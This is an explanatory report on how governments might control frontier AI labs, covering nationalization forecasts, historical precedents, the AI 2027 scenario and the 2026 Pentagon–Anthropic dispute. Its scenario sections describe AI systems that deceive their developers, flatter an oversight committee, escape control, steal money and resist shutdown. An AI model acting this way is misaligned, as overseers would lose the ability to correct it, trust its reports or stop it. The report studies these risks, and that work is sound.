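Soft nationalization is also a loose prediction. If a defense contract or a reporting rule counts, it had begun before Cheng and Katzke wrote. When a reader made this objection, their side conceded that the term fits the mildest levers badly. Their narrower forecast, that the government will add stronger levers over time while the labs remain separate private companies, is easier to test. It differs most clearly from Aschenbrenner's forecast in keeping the labs separate, since his Project could use the same contracts but would end with one merged lab.

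### Influence before any order

Officials might not need formal powers. In an argument that circulated among AI safety writers in March 2025, two government employees visit each leading lab and politely ask to follow its progress toward AGI. They say that the request is unofficial and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it. The lab agrees because refusing might bring the attention it wants to avoid. The visitors' agencies then know when to ask for more, and by the time a president signs an order, the lab has been adjusting its plans to the agencies' wishes for a year.

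The argument relies partly on broad readings of US laws on exporting military technology. Such a law could put pressure on a company that is unsure whether it applies to its model, as long as the company doubts it would win in court and knows that a lawsuit would take time and lose it contracts.

Informal control has a weakness too, because it depends on the visitors understanding what they see. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites a former lab researcher who said that the government did not really know what was happening inside the labs, and that the labs were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to it. A lab that wanted to mislead visitors would probably give them a well-prepared presentation. When informal control works, there is no order for a court to review, and the public sees little of it.

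### Would one project be safer?

Aschenbrenner thought the Project was the best of several bad options. Others spent the following year working out whether he was right.

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, supplied much of the security case. They spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators who helped them inspect data centers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In the scenario that worried them most, an American lab comes close to superintelligence, Chinese spies steal what they need, saboteurs slow the American work, and Chinese companies reach superintelligence first.

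Harris and Harris's interviewees are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the claim about every lab. Some of their findings count against a hasty central project. American data centers depend on Chinese components that could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A government project that used the same parts would have the same vulnerabilities. Harris and Harris wanted a new data center designed for security from the start, and recommended many protective steps even if no national project followed.

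Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) judged centralization "probably net bad" but stressed how uncertain this was. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote the paper, accepted that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies but doubted that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project can still compete, regulation could restrain separate companies, and rivals sometimes have reasons to expose each other's failures or publish safety research.

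A government takeover could help or hurt in the race with China. Suppose the American labs would reach AGI in 36 months and China's in 48. Merging the American labs' computing power might let them reach it in 30, which would lengthen their lead from 12 months to 18 and leave more time for a pause near the end. But if China merged its labs too and reached AGI in 42 months, the lead would return to 12 months, and everyone would have six months less to learn how to control the technology. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And a program that Congress had founded to beat China might be politically hard to stop, however large its lead.

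A single project has fewer systems to defend and can call on the government's best protection, but it is also a much more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson thought it would be harder to steal from, but that China would put more effort into trying. They were more confident that it would keep out less capable thieves.

Hadshar and Davidson worried most that a small group could use a single Western project to seize power permanently. With several labs, a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its rivals, and outside experts can notice if someone has trained a model to be secretly loyal to its maker. A single project would remove both checks and tie the only leading lab closely to the president. The OpenAI crisis suggests that it would also weaken researchers' leverage. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them, but researchers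 in the only Western project would have no rival lab to go to.

Aschenbrenner answered that power would concentrate anyway, and that elections, courts and a professional army have restrained governments for much longer than any company charter has restrained a chief executive. The disagreement therefore depends on the alternative to a merger. A single project looks dangerous compared with several well-regulated labs, but better than a single company that has pulled far ahead and answers to nobody.

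Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argued that rivals would try to stop any one country from building a technology it could use to dominate them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) summarizes their prediction that states would start with spying and cyberattacks and escalate if these failed. The three called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that an American Manhattan Project would invite such attacks because its data centers would be too large to hide.

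This argues strongly against an open race for dominance but less strongly against centralization, because China would have the same reason to sabotage a private American lab that was about to build superintelligence. The theory also assumes that each side can tell how close the other is, which is hard when the important advance may be an idea rather than a building.

### Rules for a project that might have to stop

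Hastings-Woodhouse asked how to make a central project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one was likely or wise. The paper announces four priorities but lists only three: keep measuring how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. It includes seven safety features meant to serve these aims.

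The first features concern the flow of information. Engineers would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would use a channel modeled on CRITIC, an intelligence alert system that cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

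Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the main steps, such as starting a large training run or using a new model inside the project. Before each step, engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. An audit team would check the quality of the safety work, and a separate group would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

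The project would also have a planning office to prepare for crises such as stolen model weights or a coup by the project's own members. This office would be separate from the people building AGI so that it had no reason to exaggerate foreign progress. Another team would develop ways to verify an international treaty, including controls built into chips. The project would limit how much AI could speed up its own research. If progress became 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

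A central project could apply one set of rules for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knew how to write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than those of the time, so following the rules would mean delay, which conflicts with the program's purpose of racing. A board with the legal power to stop work would also face pressure from the president, the Pentagon and a Congress that had spent heavily on winning, and could end up as isolated as OpenAI's directors.

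### What the government owned in 1945

Nearly everyone in this debate used the Manhattan Project as a comparison, although the government created the atomic industry and did not have to take it from anyone.

The basic knowledge was public, since German chemists had published their discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939. American universities did much of the research that followed. Once the Army took charge in 1942, the government classified new results and required contractors to hand over the patents on their inventions. This was fairly easy because the government was paying for the work and no company had a product to protect.

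The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom worked for contractors rather than the government. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

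The government had paid for the plants, owned them and was the only customer for what they made. By 2024 frontier AI labs, by contrast, were private companies that owned or rented their data centers, kept their training methods as trade secrets, held the model weights and sold access to their models to millions of people. Many of their researchers also owned shares, so a merger would have to settle what those shares were worth.

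Another difference was that private investors in 2025 were already paying for AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which only the state would pay for in 1942. Aschenbrenner put the project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of GDP, equal to about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that investors had committed roughly that much per year to Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture.

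The comparison does support one part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. A government can direct a secret weapons program while companies employ most of the people, which is close to the joint venture he described. The comparison also suggests a danger of races, since several of the project's scientists, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

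### The steel mills, 1952

The Korean War offers a closer precedent for a government that wants to take over an existing industry. On April 8, 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a shutdown would endanger American troops. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

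The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that an emergency does not give him that authority. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act included a procedure for requisitioning property at the time, but the government's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that part of the law lapse the following year.

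*Youngstown* makes a sudden takeover of an AI lab by presidential order legally risky. The ruling would not prevent a takeover that Congress had approved. The Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fairly, and investors valued OpenAI alone at $157 billion in October 2024. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to take part, so the ruling does little to weaken his forecast. It supports Cheng and Katzke's forecast more, because a president who relies on contracts that the companies have agreed to faces less legal risk.

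The mills also differed from an AI lab in that their seizure was easier to reverse, so the ruling offers a lab weaker protection. Truman held the mills for eight weeks and then gave them back, and the companies had lost little they could not recover. If officials seized a lab and copied its model weights, eight weeks later a court could order them to return the buildings, but it would struggle to make sure that no copy of the weights remained.

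## How the AI 2027 scenario models a lab and its government, April 2025

The predictions of 2024 were mostly about what role the state would end up with. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how a lab and its government might get there. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style.

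AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and soon far exceed human ability. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and people lose control of AI. In the other, it slows down, and a small committee of executives and officials stays in charge.

### How the authors built it

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time. The first period ran from the present to mid-2025, and each later one set out what would happen next, until the scenario reached an ending. The draft was then discarded and the scenario rewritten from the beginning, many times. According to the web edition, the scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

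Through 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, which makes those trends a much weaker guide. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for this level of AI, but its median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030.

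AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they warn that it is not their policy advice.

The scenario depends on three assumptions: OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, a Chinese company called DeepCent stays close behind, and AI gets good enough at AI research to speed it up enormously.

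AI 2027 measures this speed-up with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. About half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, which AI 2027 rounds to five.

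By August 2027 in the scenario, AI has made algorithmic progress 25 times faster, and DeepCent is two months behind. Two months now bring about as much progress as four years of ordinary research. An official who believes these numbers will see a two-month pause as a huge loss, and that view explains most of what the government does in the scenario.

### From a Pentagon contract to a joint committee

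The table shows the main steps, with OpenBrain's best model at the time, its research multiplier, and the matching level on the involvement scale.

| Date in the story | Best model and multiplier | What the government does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, 1.5 to 2 | The Pentagon contracts OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. | 2 |
| February 2027 | Agent-2, 3 | Officials see the model. After China steals it, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. | 1, then 2 |
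| May 2027 | Agent-3, 4 to 10 | The contract requires security clearances for staff who work on the models. | 2 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, 25 | The White House orders tighter security and plans to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against rival labs. | 4 |
| October 2027 | Agent-4, 50 | Officials join a committee that manages the lab. | 5 |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | Safer-1, 20 | The president uses the DPA to close five rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. | 5 |

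The Pentagon contract has the DX priority rating that the U.S.-China commission recommended in 2024, so it already includes a small element of level 4. In the original text, the Pentagon begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, while in the current web edition the Pentagon scales up its contracting.

In January 2027 OpenBrain finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other computers and survive there if it escaped. The company decides not to release it. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and so do Chinese spies. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI testers. Its executives believe that the president's administration is the only body that could still stop them, and that it might find out about the model anyway.

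Officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, talk him out of it. He adds security requirements to the contract, but China steals the model's weights before they take effect.

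By May, Agent-3 can write code better than any person. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who officials fear might leak. Losing them does the company little harm because AI now does so much of the work. One spy remains at the company. Britain's AI testers know nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain had promised to share models with them before "deployment", but it defined the word to exclude its own internal use.

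In July, rival American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the president's support. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators, who get the model a week before launch, find that someone with its weights could turn it into a dangerous aid for making biological weapons. OpenBrain releases it anyway, since customers cannot access the weights. Up to this point, no official has asked the company to hold back a release. The scenario skips level 3 of the scale, perhaps because OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models to itself without being asked.

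In August the White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees, which exposes the last spy. It also makes a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take rival labs' data centers, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and circulate a memo explaining their concerns. In tense meetings, they argue for shelving Agent-4 until they can run more tests. In October, someone leaks the memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after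 intense protests by employees.

### Ten votes

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the ending.

If OpenBrain continues, it makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. The committee receives good news from systems that have learned to tell it what it wants to hear. It gives them more and more authority and loses the ability to take that authority back.

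If OpenBrain slows down, it brings in dozens of outside safety researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving its developers, and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but speeds up research much less. The government merges the leading American labs to stay ahead of China. The other chief executives agree not to sue and to accept token payments for their computing power in exchange for places in the new organization. The committee grows to between ten and twenty people, including the president, and gains control of AI systems that could give it power over everyone else.

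In the slowdown ending, the government uses the contracts and legal powers that Cheng and Katzke described to create the single merged project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this merger "soft nationalization", though the labs stayed separate in Cheng and Katzke's version.

In both endings, the government learns important information late. A few dozen officials know about Agent-2 a month before the theft, but they depend on OpenBrain to explain it. In August, OpenBrain assures the president that its systems are fully obedient, a month before its own researchers conclude otherwise. Congress, allies and the public learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

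Executives also benefit from cooperating. In the short summary of AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders sign the expanded government contract to stay in the president's favor. They keep their jobs and avoid the regulation that their rivals want. The members of the resulting committee are biased against slowing the research down, because they would lose power if they did.

### Which steps follow from the assumptions?

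It would be surprising if the security services stayed away from a lab whose model hacks almost as well as the best experts and whose Chinese rival wants to steal it. The progression from a contract to security staff to background checks therefore follows fairly naturally. The theft of the model does too, if AI 2027 is right that a company growing as fast as OpenBrain cannot protect its weights from a determined state by early 2027.

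AI 2027 often admits that much of the rest is its authors' choice. They were "not at all confident" about the type of Pentagon contract and picked one to be concrete. They thought it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak and perhaps no committee. The committee's 6–4 vote does not come from a model of politics.

AI 2027 also makes a questionable choice in having an employee protest save the chief executive. OpenAI's staff could bring back Sam Altman in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. By June 2027 in the scenario, most of OpenBrain's employees can no longer contribute usefully to its research, so a threat to resign should worry the White House much less, though they could still embarrass it by talking to reporters.

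Congress and the courts do little in the scenario, which is an obvious objection to it. AI 2027 replies in a footnote that both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills only eight weeks after it began, so the strength of this reply depends on how fast AI research is moving. If AI makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, eight weeks bring almost eight years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate, and a ruling might well come too late. If instead everything between February and October 2027 happened five times more slowly, which AI 2027 calls plausible, those eight months would become more than three years, leaving time for hearings, new laws, lawsuits and at least one national election.

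The use of the Defense Production Act is also hard to believe. AI 2027 concedes that taking data centers from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", so in the scenario the government wins them over with seats in the merged project. That might satisfy the executives, but their shareholders would be giving up enormously expensive equipment for token payments, and some of them would surely sue. Paying a fair price would be easier to defend in court, but the president would find it much harder to raise the money.

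*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a broader objection, that a scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is plausible. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is about 17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as one of many possible futures, say they explored other branches, and offered prizes for the best alternatives. They defend the amount of detail on the grounds that it lets critics point to the step they reject and lets everyone check later who was right.

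That seems a good defense of writing scenarios, but it also limits how readers should use AI 2027. The scenario is better evidence that a joint committee could arise from an ordinary defense contract, without any new law, than that one will arise.

### Three companies close together

By the start of 2026, several American companies were competing for the lead, which made the scenario's assumption of a single dominant lab look doubtful. In January, a researcher working with the AI 2027 team published a variant in which two fictional rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain.

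The government starts out much as before. After China steals Agent-2, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies. But competition pushes the companies to release their agents earlier, and in mid-2027 a flaw in software that NeuroMorph's model had rewritten kills four hospital patients. The White House sends more officials to oversee the companies. Congress passes a law that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security tests and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

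The rivals matter most after the leak about Agent-4. The president orders OpenBrain and Elaris to let their models test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials judge that Agent-4 is probably working against people and order OpenBrain to shut it down, which is level 4. In November the president uses the DPA to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy, and sets up an oversight committee there. Close American allies later get seats on the committee with limited votes.

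A second strong lab gives the government another source of technical evidence and another company to support, so cooperating no longer guarantees OpenBrain's position. The government still ends up at level 5, with a joint committee and most of the computing power in one company.

These differences can't all be credited to competition, because the variant also makes the government somewhat more competent and AI slightly easier to make safe, and it has Agent-4 resist being shut down. The president's better decisions could come from the extra competence alone. The story also doesn't end especially well, since hostile AI systems still bargain for a large share of humanity's future.

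Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the variant's events and found them at least plausible. This softens the original footnote about Congress, since they now seem to allow that Congress could act in time if people have visibly died. In the first story, the dangers stay secret until October. The variant is still set in 2027, but the team thought much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035, because events depend more on how fast AI improves once it automates research than on when that automation begins.

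### Slower progress, stronger companies and diplomacy

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a wider range of assumptions. It sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant developer or several competitors build the most advanced AI.

In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose interest. By early 2027, American and Chinese policymakers no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military advantage. Both countries keep funding AI-driven cyber tools, but as one priority among many. Nobody has much reason to take over a lab.

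In one of the two endings, a company publishes the weights of a strong agent, and hackers remove its safeguards. After a wave of attacks, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ban is level 0 on the scale because it applies to everyone, but it could affect a company whose business depends on open models more than a level 4 order about a single product would.

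Big AI, another of the scenarios, assumes capable agents that still need human supervision, and in it the companies gain the upper hand. After a series of deepfakes, some of them targeting the president, executives of the major labs privately urge him to restrict open models. He does, which weakens the labs' competitors. In the darker ending, five American companies dominate the market so thoroughly that they can put serious pressure on European regulators by threatening to leave Europe. Big AI's executives get protection and keep their independence, which executives in AI 2027 give up in exchange for protection.

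Diplomacy is the most useful comparison with AI 2027 because AI speeds up its own development in both. In Diplomacy, the leading company, FrontierAI, voluntarily gives its new model to CAISI for testing around the start of 2027 (level 1). CAISI wants more time and urges the company to delay the release, and the chief executive agrees (level 3). The testers approve a staged release that September.

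Later that year the model temporarily escapes the company's control and steals a modest amount of money. The president calls on American labs to pause further deployments, and governments pool money for safety research. The United States and China eventually agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but both let development continue inside the labs. No government merges its companies, though one ending leads to an international licensing system.

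The contrast suggests that fast progress alone doesn't determine what governments do. In AI 2027, officials keep the alarming event, a theft by China, within a small circle and treat it as a reason to race. In Diplomacy, a public accident frightens several countries at once and leads them to cooperate. Two groups of writers imagined these reactions, so the contrast is a hypothesis about politics rather than a finding.

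### What players do in the exercises

Tabletop exercises could test such guesses a little, because the scenario's writers don't control the players' choices. In a note in its October 2027 chapter, *AI 2027* credits the exercises with making its authors think more concretely, but the note doesn't include how often players acting as presidents took over a lab or players acting as executives resisted. Published results elsewhere are limited.

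One player has described two games run in the AI 2027 team's format. In the first, the American administration was much more worried and capable than the organizers expected a real one to be. It led an international pause, and the human side won easily. In the second, China was the worried and capable government, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AI side won easily. The player attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the scenario's premise that the American president matters more than anyone else outside the company.

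Organizers have also adapted the exercise to other subjects. Sentient Futures, an animal welfare group, ran a version in Warsaw in which players acting as governments, AI labs, food companies, funders and campaigners negotiated for three hours over four rounds. The organizers chose players for their potential influence on the animal movement, so the game is a poor guide to how governments treat AI labs. A player who had tried the original format complained that the outcome depended too much on quick decisions by the person running the game.

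The facilitators of an older, unrelated game about an AI race between states and companies reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. They found that racing made the situation less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risks.

The best evidence on how officials might deal with a lab comes from the research institute RAND, which ran exercises in 2025 about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In at least one of them, described in *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) convened a mock committee of the National Security Council four times to recommend a response to a robot insurgency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the "Two Moonshots" scenario describes another exercise, about a Chinese crash program and an American AI company that wanted government support. Before the players could decide whether to help, they had to judge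 whether the company's technical claims were true. They concluded that the government needed more expertise of its own and an agreed framework for working with such companies. In the AI 2027 scenario, the US government has neither in August 2027, when the president asks whether the AI is on his side and gets an answer only from OpenBrain, the company that built it.

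## Military contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

In AI 2027, the Pentagon works with one leading lab, and the president uses the Defense Production Act against that lab's rivals in 2027. The real Pentagon had contracts with four labs by July 2025, and in February 2026 it threatened to use the act against one of them.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI (CDAO, 2025). The department can spend up to $200 million on each contract, but a lab might receive far less.

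OpenAI had said in June that all uses under its contract had to comply with its usage policies. Anthropic's terms are better known because they ended up in court. The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for some things it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

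Both bans existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic delivered Claude Gov, its model for national security agencies, it could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon seemed content with this. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that his company was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks.

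### "All lawful uses"

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing all lawful uses in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

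Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), later supported the point about surveillance in a brief to a federal appeals court. They argued that existing law does not protect Americans when the government applies AI to its large collections of personal data. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones. An analyst might need a day to work out one owner's habits, so the agency would do it only for a few suspects. An AI system could do it for every owner, and each step might still be legal.

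The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, bans on these uses would have had little effect on it, and the dispute was mainly about who would interpret them. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. For example, an officer who approves a target every few seconds on an AI system's recommendation is in control by some definitions but not by others.

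Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

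The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On Thursday Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which both have military customers, to stop renting computing power to Anthropic.

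Several agencies obeyed that same day. A State Department instruction was to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### What the DPA could have compelled

Hegseth never used the DPA against Anthropic, so no court has decided what the law would have allowed. Its priority power lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before others. A company that willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year. But the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale.

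An order for more copies of Claude Gov, ahead of other customers, would fit easily within the law. An order for the same model without the two bans is harder to judge. Anthropic could argue that the bans were part of its regular terms. The government could answer that Commerce can override the exception for such terms, and that a company already delivering the model can clearly deliver it without two contract clauses. Because the bans were only contractual, such an order would have given Hegseth most of what he wanted without changing the model.

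An order to retrain Claude to do things it had learned to refuse would have required the broadest reading of the DPA, because the government would have been demanding a product that did not exist. Trump's 2020 order under the DPA for General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold, is only a partial precedent, because the company was already preparing to make them. Anthropic would have fought the order, and would probably also have argued that the government cannot dictate the values a company expresses through its model. Even if Anthropic had lost, a court would have struggled to tell whether reluctant engineers had retrained the model properly.

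Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because a military that depends on one supplier has good reason to worry that the supplier will refuse its requests. However, an official who seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic's engineers would be unlikely to force them to build a model for the military.

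### OpenAI signs

Sam Altman announced late on Friday that OpenAI had agreed to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement respected the same two limits, and OpenAI added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons.

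OpenAI put more trust in technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled, and some of its employees with security clearances would stay involved. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called this "safety theater".

Critics pointed out that a promise to obey existing surveillance law permits a lot of surveillance. On March 2, Altman said that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding terms to the contract. The new terms barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

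Within three days, the Pentagon had accepted a written limit on surveillance similar to one it had punished Anthropic for keeping. It may have accepted OpenAI's version because the wording refers to existing law and to the government's intentions, which leaves officials more room to decide what the limit covers. The Pentagon may also have been more flexible with a company that had not criticized it in public, an explanation the courts later had to consider.

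### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, using two laws. Each defines supply-chain risk in its own way.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| The danger | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use |
| What it covers | The military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence or command | An agency's information technology more broadly |
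| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which milder measures were considered | Notify the supplier and let it respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws bar agencies and their contractors from buying the excluded product for the work covered. They did not require Anthropic to change anything. A company that makes radar software for the Pentagon could not use Claude for that software, but it could still use Claude to write its advertising. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for it.

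The dispute had started at level 2 of the involvement scale, and the ban and the designations took it to level 4.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means.

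The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic and declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. The two decisions let Anthropic keep its contracts with other agencies but not sign new defense contracts, as Axios explained in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

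In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The main evidence was the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

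The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the email showed instead that officials were making a public example of Anthropic while privately expecting to settle. Her interpretation fits the evidence better, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to seek a new contract with a company it expected to sabotage its systems.

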